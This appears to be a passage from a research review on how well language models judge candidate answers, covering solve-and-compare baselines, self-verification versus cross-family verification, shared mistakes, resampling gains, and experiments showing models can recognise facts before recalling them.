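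The rise in TPR fits the solve-and-compare baseline, in which TPR equals the verifier's own solving accuracy. The flat TNR fits less well, because a verifier that solves more problems should also catch more wrong answers, unless it shares more of the remaining mistakes. When the researchers repeated the test with two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before their verdicts, TNR rose in all three subjects as problems became easier. These two models may have come closer to the baseline because long reasoning gave them more room to finish their own solutions.

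### Why strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch

The solver's strength affected verdicts most when the answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as solvers became stronger. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per solver for each problem.

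TPR changed much less. It was mostly above 70% and approached 100% on correct answers from the strongest solvers. Even with a TPR of 100%, a TNR of 17% gives a balanced accuracy of only 58.5%.

The researchers suggest that weak solvers make errors that can be spotted without solving the problem. They had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong solutions for three kinds of such errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These became less frequent as solvers became stronger.

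In one problem that shows the difference, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (probability 25/36) or both pick 2 (probability 1/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly but then also counted the odd sums and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. Its solution contained no contradiction, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it, repeating in its explanation the claim that both numbers had to be odd.

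The same verifier therefore found the right answer to this problem when judging one candidate and missed it when judging another. This violates the solve-and-compare baseline's assumption that the verifier's attempt is independent of the candidate. Under that assumption, TNR can never be lower than the share of problems the verifier solves, so a TNR of 17% would mean that Qwen2.5-72B could solve at most 17% of the problems behind those wrong answers. Persuasive solutions could also explain the low TNR, and the primes example shows that they can mislead a verifier that is able to solve the problem.

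Shared mistakes probably contribute too. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, and the next section covers how similarity between solver and verifier affects verdicts. Errors in the reference answers could also exaggerate the trend. If a reference answer is wrong, a strong solver's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a verifier loses credit for accepting it.

TNR also declined with the two long-reasoning Qwen3 models and with Qwen3-235B, a much larger verifier. It still declined when the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the candidate, but the candidate was already in the prompt and could have influenced the solution. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, reports that making a judge commit to its own answer before it sees the candidate can prevent it from accepting wrong answers, but only on tasks where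 the judge's own answer is right.

### How solving accuracy relates to balanced accuracy

On average across all problems, the verifiers that solved more also judged better, and the relation was nearly linear. It was weakest for natural language reasoning. The pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty.

On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, balanced accuracy still rose almost linearly with a verifier's own solving accuracy (correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, solved 10–30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and was flat in the other two subjects. On easy problems, solved 80–90% of the time, it rose gradually until the verifier's solving accuracy reached about 90%, and then rose steeply.

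The researchers give approximate figures for several verifiers in mathematics. The last column below shows the range of each verifier's solve-and-compare baseline, from always repeating the candidate's mistake to never repeating it.

| Average solving accuracy of the 15 models | Verifier | Verifier's own solving accuracy | Verifier's balanced accuracy | Solve-and-compare baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
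| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | 40–70% |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% | 60–80% |
| 40–50% | A weaker solver | 50% | 70% | 50–75% |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% | 80–90% |

On the harder problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored at the top of its range. It could get there by solving and comparing only if it never repeated a candidate's mistake, so it probably got some help from the candidates or from checking their steps. On the medium problems, Qwen3-32B scored below its range, so it would have judged better by solving each problem independently and comparing answers. These comparisons are rough because they use only average solving accuracies.

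The table also shows that a strong correlation can go with a small effect. On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose by only five points as solving accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, while the baseline would rise by at least 15 points.

On the easiest problems, those solved more than 90% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had solving accuracies near 100%, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. The baseline would be close to 100% for both, so at least one scored well below it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even among verifiers that can all solve a problem, some are better at noticing subtle errors. This matters for newer models because more problems become easy as models improve.

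Results came closest to the baseline on hard natural language reasoning problems, where balanced accuracy surprisingly fell below 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a "solve-and-match" strategy, in which the verifier solves the problem itself and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own. Suppose a verifier solves 20% of a set of three-option questions and otherwise picks between the two wrong options at random. It would accept 20% of correct candidates and reject 60% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 40%. With ten options, it would rarely pick the same wrong option as the candidate, and its balanced accuracy would be about 56%. Scores fell below chance only in the subject that included three-option questions.

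The differences between difficulty levels are less certain than the overall trend, because each correlation comes from only 15 verifiers, several of them closely related. Even with 15 independent models, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.97, which includes the values just below 0.85 that would count as weaker here.

The same 15 models also defined the difficulty of the problems. If they solve a group of problems only 20% of the time on average, most of them must have low solving accuracy on it, which leaves less variation to correlate with anything. The same happens with easy problems. Part of the contrast between medium problems and the rest may therefore come from how the groups were formed. Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns when they instead measured difficulty by how much eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B disagreed with one another. This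 measure does not use reference answers, but it still describes what was hard for a small model of that period.

### Do verifiers check the candidate or solve the problem again?

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared a model's judging on questions it could answer itself with its judging on questions it could not. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Most of the questions were new and about business and finance, and the rest were mathematics and reasoning questions from the existing test MT-Bench. Three analysts marked each answer, with access to a reference answer that people had written or corrected. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the six models then judged the answers, and each verdict was the majority of five attempts with reasoning.

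The scores below are Cohen's kappa for agreement with the analysts, where zero means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | No reference, judge's own answer right | No reference, judge's own answer wrong | Human reference, judge's own answer right | Human reference, judge's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
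| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the analysts on questions it had answered wrongly. The average kappa was 0.42 when the judge's own answer was right and 0.12 when it was wrong. With a human reference, the averages were 0.59 and 0.65 respectively. This suggests that the judges did poorly on the questions they had failed mainly because they didn't know the right answer, and that the answers to those questions were unlikely to be harder to mark.

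Krumdick and colleagues also gave each judge its own answer as the reference. This hardly changed the averages, which were 0.44 for questions the judge had answered correctly and 0.15 for the others, possibly because the judges were already comparing candidates with their own answers. A human reference still helped on questions they had answered correctly, so being able to solve a problem did not ensure a good verdict.

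When the researchers supplied wrong references, judges wrongly rejected many correct answers, but in some cases a judge identified the error and overruled the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this conflict by swapping reference answers and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted information learned in training. A judge's own answer can therefore influence its verdict even when its instructions set another standard.

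Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, built a mathematical model of the idea that judges solve the question again. It works like the solve-and-compare baseline, with the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. With k options, such a judge does better than chance only if it solves more than 1/k of the questions. If it shares the candidate's mistakes more often than an even spread would produce, the threshold for its solving accuracy p rises to q / (1 + q), in the notation of the previous section. With the 60% rate of shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, p would have to be above 37.5%.

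They tested the model on answers that an AI system produced while a separate program improved its written instructions. The judge's scores did not affect which changes the program kept. The scores distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance on research mathematics, where the judge's own solving accuracy was near the minimum, but they were useful on factual questions and graduate-level science. This fits the model but does not prove that the judge solved each question again, because a task that is hard to solve can also be hard to check by other methods.

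Saunders and colleagues had noted that a judge can raise its score on a pooled set of questions just by recognising which ones are hard. Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question. Zhou and colleagues selected four correct and four incorrect answers per problem, which also reduces this effect, except on very easy and very hard problems, where solvers often produced too few of one kind.

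Other results show that solving the problem again is only part of the explanation. *S2J* (2025) measured how often judges made wrong judgements on problems they had solved correctly. The average was 37.3% before they were trained to connect the two skills. These judges were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning. They did not give single verdicts of the kind discussed here, so the figure is not directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' error rates.

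*Hard2Verify* had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On nearly all problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. A model that repeated its reasoning and accepted every step would have scored the same on both. The difference suggests that the models recognised some of their own errors, although a model that rejected too many steps could also score higher on a solution that was mostly wrong.

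Instructions can also push a verifier towards one approach. In their main prompt, Zhou and colleagues asked the verifier to identify mistakes but did not specify a method. One of the comparison prompts in *AgentV-RL* (2026) included an instruction to inspect the given steps and not to write a new full solution. With such a prompt, verdicts may depend less on whether the verifier can solve the whole problem, but the verifier may have more trouble finding an error that no single step reveals, such as a forgotten case.

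### What this means for filtering answers

Filtering can help weak solvers more than strong solvers because weak solvers' mistakes are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter 64 answers per problem and measured the accuracy of the answers it accepted. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time on average, filtering reduced the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. This was one of the more favourable cases; across whole subjects, filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver.

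On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o, the larger model, had filtered its answers. GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it solved the problems itself. Judging took it fewer tokens (short pieces of text) than solving, with 193 per verdict compared with 482 per solution.

Filtering with GPT-4o, the stronger verifier, was little better than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, very hard problems, and answers from strong solvers. Neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points in these cases.

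## Judging one's own answers and those of other models

A verifier can judge its own answers, those of a related model or those of an unrelated one. Lu and colleagues compared these cases in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, titled *Beyond Solving* in its conference version. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama3 and DeepSeek families. Sixteen were base models, which are trained mainly to continue text. The other 21 had also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

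The problems came from nine datasets. Two contained mathematics (GSM8K and 963 AIME problems) and four contained multiple-choice questions on science, social science and common sense. The researchers used programs to generate the other three, which contained Sudoku puzzles, 3SAT formulas and 4 × 4 matrix multiplications.

In *self-verification*, a model judges its own answers. In *family verification*, it judges those of other models in its family, and in *cross-family verification*, those of models from other families. The instructions presented every candidate as a student's answer, so they did not indicate when a model was judging its own. The families are not entirely separate, because all four DeepSeek models are Qwen models retrained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. A DeepSeek model judging a Qwen model's answers still counted as cross-family verification.

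### Why accuracy hides a verifier's value

A common way to use verdicts is resampling, which means drawing answers from a solver until the verifier accepts one. If the solver is right with probability s, the share of accepted answers that are right is

precision = s × TPR / [s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)].

*Verifier gain* is precision minus s. The table shows two verifiers that judge a solver with s = 60%.

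| TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain | Average draws until an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 74% | 73% | 13 points | 1.4 |
| 67% | 85% | 74% | 87% | 27 points | 2.2 |

Out of 100 answers, the first verifier accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, while the second accepts about 40 right ones and 6 wrong ones. Accuracy counts rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equal errors. In resampling, however, rejecting a right answer only leads to another draw, while accepting a wrong one ends the search.

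If A is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and J is TPR + TNR − 1, the gain can also be written as

verifier gain = s(1 − s) × J / A.

Balanced accuracy depends only on J, so it can also miss differences in gain. A verifier with a TPR of 50% and a TNR of 90% has the same 70% balanced accuracy as the first verifier in the table, but its gain is 28 points because it accepts far fewer answers.

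Lu and colleagues checked the measure by actually resampling with 144 solver-verifier pairs, and found that verifier gain strongly predicted the improvement.

The formula can still predict the wrong size of gain, because it pools answers to all problems. Suppose a solver always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and a verifier has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%. The pooled precision is 82%, which implies a gain of 32 points. But resampling answers to each problem until the verifier accepts one leaves accuracy at 50%, since every accepted answer to an unsolvable problem is wrong. The gain appears only if the system may leave problems unanswered. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found this kind of error on the GPQA science questions, where a forecast from pooled verdict rates overstated the gain about twofold.

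### What unlimited resampling can reach

Sampling more answers cannot remove the wrong ones that a verifier accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on short programming tasks. Their verifier was a set of unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were actually correct.

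Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so these models cannot match GPT-4o by resampling, however many attempts they make.

This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch. Their finding concerns the share of wrong answers that are accepted, not the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that wrong programs from stronger models pass a fixed set of tests more often. Stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a weak solver is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, 81% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong solver is right 90% of the time and 30% of its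 wrong programs pass, the figure is 97%.

Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from accepting a wrong program. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation cost nothing. If the harm is large enough, it is best to make no attempts. Models usually produce an accepted program within a few attempts on easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

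### Results for the 37 models

Among the post-trained models, better solvers gave more accurate verdicts in self-verification, family verification and cross-family verification. In self-verification this is partly automatic, because a model that accepts all its own answers has a verdict accuracy equal to its solving accuracy. The relation is more informative in cross-family verification, where the share of correct candidate answers does not depend on the verifier's own solving accuracy.

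Better solvers also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or from other models in their family. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models gained somewhat from verifying their own answers, but the stronger DeepSeek and Qwen3 models gained almost nothing. Verification by a model from another family gave the largest gains, and strong reasoning models benefited most from it.

Comparing Qwen models before and after post-training gave a similar result. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models wrongly rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their wrong ones, and their gain from self-verification fell. Their gain from judging other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

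Part of this contrast comes from differences between the solvers. A strong model that judges its own answers is judging a strong solver, but many of the solvers it judges from other families are weak. A verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% would add 27 points to a solver that is right 40% of the time, but only 6 points to one that is right 90% of the time. A strong solver's mistakes may also be hard for every verifier to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. To show that a model is especially lenient towards its own answers, an experiment has to give the same wrong answers to several verifiers.

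In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models that read both images and text answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged all of the group's 20,394 wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers' statistical model accounted for differences in how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each solver's errors were.

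All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At 2.32 times the odds, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' comparable wrong answers would accept 78% of its own. These models were poor judges overall, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers on average, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models or to text.

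### Similarity between solver and verifier

Lu and colleagues next asked whether verifiers are also lenient towards models that resemble them. They took 12 post-trained models, three from each family, and converted every solution into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar content. They measured how similar two models were by averaging the cosine similarity between their solutions to the same problems. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

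The more similar the solver and verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both in the 24 pairings within families and in the 108 across families. In pairings across families, gain fell as similarity increased, but within families it was too small to show a clear relation.

The researchers then measured similarity by the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, after adjusting for solvers whose text is easy for any model to predict. Wrongful acceptances again rose with similarity, both within and across model families. Gain fell with similarity across families but rose very slightly within them.

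Text embeddings reflect wording and subject matter as well as mistakes. Two strong models may also have similar solutions just because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured similarity from the models' answers and adjusted for accurate models agreeing more often. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them (average correlation 0.84), and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy.

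Choosing a verifier from another model family does not reliably avoid shared mistakes. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimated a correlation of 0.83 between their failures on the MATH dataset. Combining the two models' answers raised accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

### Why models accept their own mistakes

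Lu and colleagues suggest that verifiers favour reasoning that resembles their own. A verifier might also solve the problem again and make the same mistake. Or the solver may already have checked its work and corrected the errors it could catch, leaving few for another check to find.

#### Favouring familiar answers or repeating mistakes

Early studies often confused a model's favouritism towards its own answers with the quality of those answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer every time when the other answer comes from a much weaker model. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each solver. The table shows how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, adjusted for differences between models and datasets.

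| Verifier | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36 points | 10 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 19 points | 5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 18 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 points | 13 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 13 points | 14 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6 points | 13 points |

The preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), but the difference was clear in only some models. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model's general preference for its own output cannot fully explain the leniency towards errors.

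The extra acceptance of correct answers does not prove favouritism either. A verifier that solves each question again will usually repeat its own correct answers and so accept them. It will reject some of the other models' correct answers because it gets those questions wrong. Repeating answers therefore produces a preference in both columns, even if the verifier does not favour its own style.

Hiding the candidate answer separates the two explanations better, because a model cannot favour text it is not shown. For 1,503 wrong answers, Jin and colleagues had the same model answer the question again without the candidate. It was right 125 times, and in 1,138 cases (76%) it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. Repeated mistakes could therefore explain most of the wrongful acceptances.

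Jin and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the second solution with a narrower check. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the candidate answer from a rival. A fresh copy of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and the verdict depended on what it reported. This lowered the rate of wrongful acceptances by 14.6 points compared with the best method that judged independently of the candidate.

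In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found the same leniency in short trivia answers, which contain no reasoning for the model to recognise. Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, a verifier gain of about 6 points. It was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers, even the most plausible ones. A model's own wrong answer is the one it rated most probable, so this difference fits a model repeating its mistakes better than one favouring familiar reasoning.

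*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that judges favour their own wrong answers mainly on questions they solve badly, and that reasoning at length before the verdict makes them do so less.

#### The role of the label

A model may also treat an error differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error, which the model had not written, into either the user's message or the model's reply. Across 14 models without long reasoning, models were on average 64.5% less likely to correct the error when it was in their reply.

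This cannot explain Lu and colleagues' results, because their verifiers saw every candidate as a student's answer. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. Even then, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They missed the rest either because they repeated the mistake or because they lacked the knowledge to correct it.

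*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also used errors planted by the researchers, and found no general advantage for a second model. A fresh copy of the same model did better at reviewing code, while a different model did better at reviewing documents. A review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, more than two reviews by the same model. A reviewer is not especially likely to repeat planted errors, which may be why the same model did well on code.

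#### Having checked already

Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong" to test whether solvers had already checked their work. They found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from self-verification.

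The four families compared here differ in many other ways, including how well they solve problems. The phrases also do not show that a check found anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined everything that eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and two of DeepSeek's retrained models, wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these later passages only confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning took up 16.8–47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points.

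Late checks correct so few errors that many remain for a later verifier to find, so they alone are unlikely to explain a gain near zero. Kang and colleagues did not count checks made before a model's first answer, which may correct more. Models also often confirm wrong answers, as they would if they repeated their mistakes.

Repeated mistakes are therefore the explanation with the most direct support, and they occur in models that do not check while solving. Lu and colleagues' data cannot separate this explanation from favouritism, since similar models tend to share both style and errors. The data also cannot isolate the effect of checks made while solving. An experiment could isolate it by stopping a reasoning model at its first answer and testing whether its gain from self-verification returns.

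### Self-verification in older base models

Song and colleagues found that self-verification improved with scale. They studied base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged them itself, and the researchers measured how much filtering the answers by these judgements raised accuracy. The smallest models gained nothing. For the others, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining computation, provided that the model gave reasons and a score from 1 to 10.

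The gain in points did not show this trend. A solver that improves from 60% to 72% gains 12 of the 40 points available, or 30%. One that improves from 90% to 94% gains only 4 points, but this is 40% of the 10 available.

This difference in measurement does not fully reconcile the two studies. For pooled verdicts, the gain as a share of the available room is

1 − (1 − TNR) / A,

where A is again the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The share is therefore close to zero when a verifier accepts wrong answers almost as readily as answers in general. The wrongful acceptances that Lu and colleagues found in strong models reduce this measure as well.

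Post-training is a more likely reason for the difference, because Song and colleagues left it out and Lu and colleagues found that it reduced the gain from self-verification. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers that the models themselves had accepted. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training can therefore leave a model with few errors that it is able to catch.

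The two studies agree more closely when the solver and verifier are different models. Song and colleagues found that gains grew with verifier size when the solver was fixed, and shrank with solver size when the verifier was fixed.

### Which tasks gain most

Lu and colleagues found that verdict accuracy was highest relative to solving accuracy on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME. These tasks also showed larger gains than the others in all three kinds of verification. Multiple-choice questions, which mostly depend on knowledge, gained less. The researchers' explanation is that checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as producing it.

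One of their 3SAT problems has six conditions on four true-or-false variables, and each condition holds if the variable d is true. Any of the eight assignments with d true is therefore correct. Checking an answer against the six conditions is easier than solving the problem and comparing answers, and more reliable because correct answers can differ.

The question format may explain part of the difference between tasks. All four sets of knowledge questions were multiple choice, where models often pick the same wrong option. Suppose a solver and a verifier each solve 60% of the problems independently, and the verifier judges an answer by comparing it with its own. Verifier gain is 32 points if they make the same mistake in 20% of the cases where both are wrong, but 19 points if they do so in 60%.

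Two results suggest that format is only part of the explanation. Matrix multiplication has open answers but was not among the tasks that gained most. A quick check exists for large matrices, but it saves little work on 4 × 4 ones. Song and colleagues also used open trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, where filtering improved the Qwen-2 models' accuracy by less than one point.

Even on Sudoku, Song and colleagues found that only models with 70 billion parameters or more gained substantially from filtering. On their 4 × 4 puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing.

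Checking can help even on knowledge questions if the system may decline to answer. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a system either certified an answer after checking its steps or gave none. On GPQA, the solver's first answers were right 56.3% of the time, and the certified answers were right 87.6% of the time. But the system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts, so about 31% of all attempts produced a correct certified answer.

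## Recognising facts and recalling them

Filtering answers by a model's verdicts adds little on knowledge questions. One explanation is that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. Davidson and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching models facts and measuring, at each stage of training, whether the models could produce a fact and whether they could judge it.

Real facts are unsuitable for such a test because it is hard to estimate how often a given fact appears in a model's training text, even with full access to that text. The researchers therefore invented facts that appeared only in the training they gave the model. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

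| Task | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the fact | What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Hoibalbali |
| Judging a true candidate | Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | Yes |
| Judging a false candidate | Is Hoibalbali the cure for malaria? | No |

The facts covered politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, with 25 in each category. The models were trained only on statements such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", with ten wordings per fact, and never on the questions. They judged each candidate answer twice, once when asked whether it was correct and once when asked whether it was incorrect, to offset any tendency to agree.

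The researchers used four open model families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), each in two sizes, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. In the first of three training phases, the models learned the invented facts. The second and third phases both started from the models trained in the first. The second trained them on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia, and the third trained them on the sentences stating the invented facts, with a new answer in place of the old one.

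### Models learn to judge a fact before they can produce it

In all eight models, verdicts improved before answers did. Partway through the first phase, a model could judge the facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. This gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but it remained in Phi-4 Mini at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training sentences, could fall steadily throughout without revealing that a gap had opened or closed.

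A model that judges only by recalling the answer and comparing has an accuracy limit of (1 + p) / 2, which is close to 50% when it can recall almost none of the facts. The early verdicts were more accurate than that, so the models recognised something about the facts that they could not yet recall.

The models may not have recognised much. A model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria because of what it already knows about malaria. To accept the true candidate, it needs only some association between two invented names. A harder test would offer a different invented drug as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. Davidson and colleagues used real diseases because they wanted a clear right answer, and nobody can say whether a second invented drug also cures an invented disease.

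Acceptance of the true candidates, measured separately, also rose before production did in nearly every category and model, so the order of learning does not depend entirely on these easy rejections. The models rejected the false candidates about as often as before, so they had not become more willing to accept everything.

### Verdicts survive later training better

When the models went on to train on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the invented ones. Their verdicts got worse more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher score in larger models and in models that had trained for longer on the invented facts.

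Part of this difference comes from how the two abilities are scored. Suppose a model forgets 60% of the facts, so that it can neither produce them nor accept the true candidates, but still rejects every false candidate. Its production score falls from 100% to 40%, while its balanced accuracy falls only from 100% to 70%. Forgetting an invented drug should hardly affect whether a model rejects it as a cure for malaria, so forgetting should have had little effect on that part of the verdict score in this experiment. A fairer comparison would be between production and acceptance of the true candidates alone.

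### Accepting both the old answer and the new one

After the third phase, the models produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked for verdicts they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. A model that judged answers by comparing them with the one it recalled would have rejected the old answer, so this is further evidence that verdicts on facts do not depend only on recall.

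None of the new training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. The researchers note that real reports of a new fact also rarely mention that an earlier one no longer holds.

Accepting both answers is a mistake only if they cannot both be right. A disease can have two cures, and "a cure for Blue Striped Axzazari" does not rule out another. Other facts have one right answer at a time, but the old answer is still right for an earlier period. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) therefore tested models on facts that change over time, with the period stated in the question. After training on texts that included the old facts, a model scored 0.782 out of 1 for producing the old fact when asked about the earlier period. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 0.954. A model can keep both facts and give the right one for each period, at least when producing answers.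 Adding dates to the verdict questions would show whether a model that accepts both answers has confused them or remembers both correctly.

Studies of how to update a model's knowledge usually measure only the answers it produces. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), for example, counted how often a small Qwen model still gave the outdated answer to reworded questions. On one dataset, this happened 9.81% of the time with LoRA, a common training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and 1.28% of the time with the paper's proposed method. Such a test would miss an outdated answer that a model no longer produces but still accepts as correct.

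### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To see whether large commercial models behave the same way, Davidson and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real events from 2002 to 2024. They could not control these models' training data, so they chose three subjects that receive different amounts of coverage.

| Subject | Expected coverage | Facts per year | How the researchers made false candidates |
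|---|---|---|---|
| Closing value of the S&P 500 share index | High | 100 | Changed the value by up to 2% |
| Final scores of NBA basketball games | Medium | 50 | Changed the scores by 1 to 10 points |
| Winning Mega Millions lottery numbers | Low | 40 | Changed two of the five main numbers by 1 to 20 |

When little had been written about an event, models could neither produce the fact nor judge it. With more coverage they could judge it but often not produce it, and with a great deal they could do both. They tended to do both for recent events, which the growing web covers more fully. This began in earlier years for share prices than for basketball scores, and models never fully managed it for lottery numbers. These results match the order in the training experiment, although the researchers inferred the amount of coverage from the subject and year rather than counting texts.

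Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle regime. GPT 5.4 could produce half of the scores, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose two people propose different scores for a game and one of them is right. If the two verdicts are independent, GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both about 10%, and neither about 18%.

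The averages over all three subjects and all years look different. The last column of the table gives the limit, (1 + p) / 2, for a model that only recalls and compares.

| Model | Facts produced | True candidates accepted | False candidates rejected | Balanced accuracy | Limit for recalling and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
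| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

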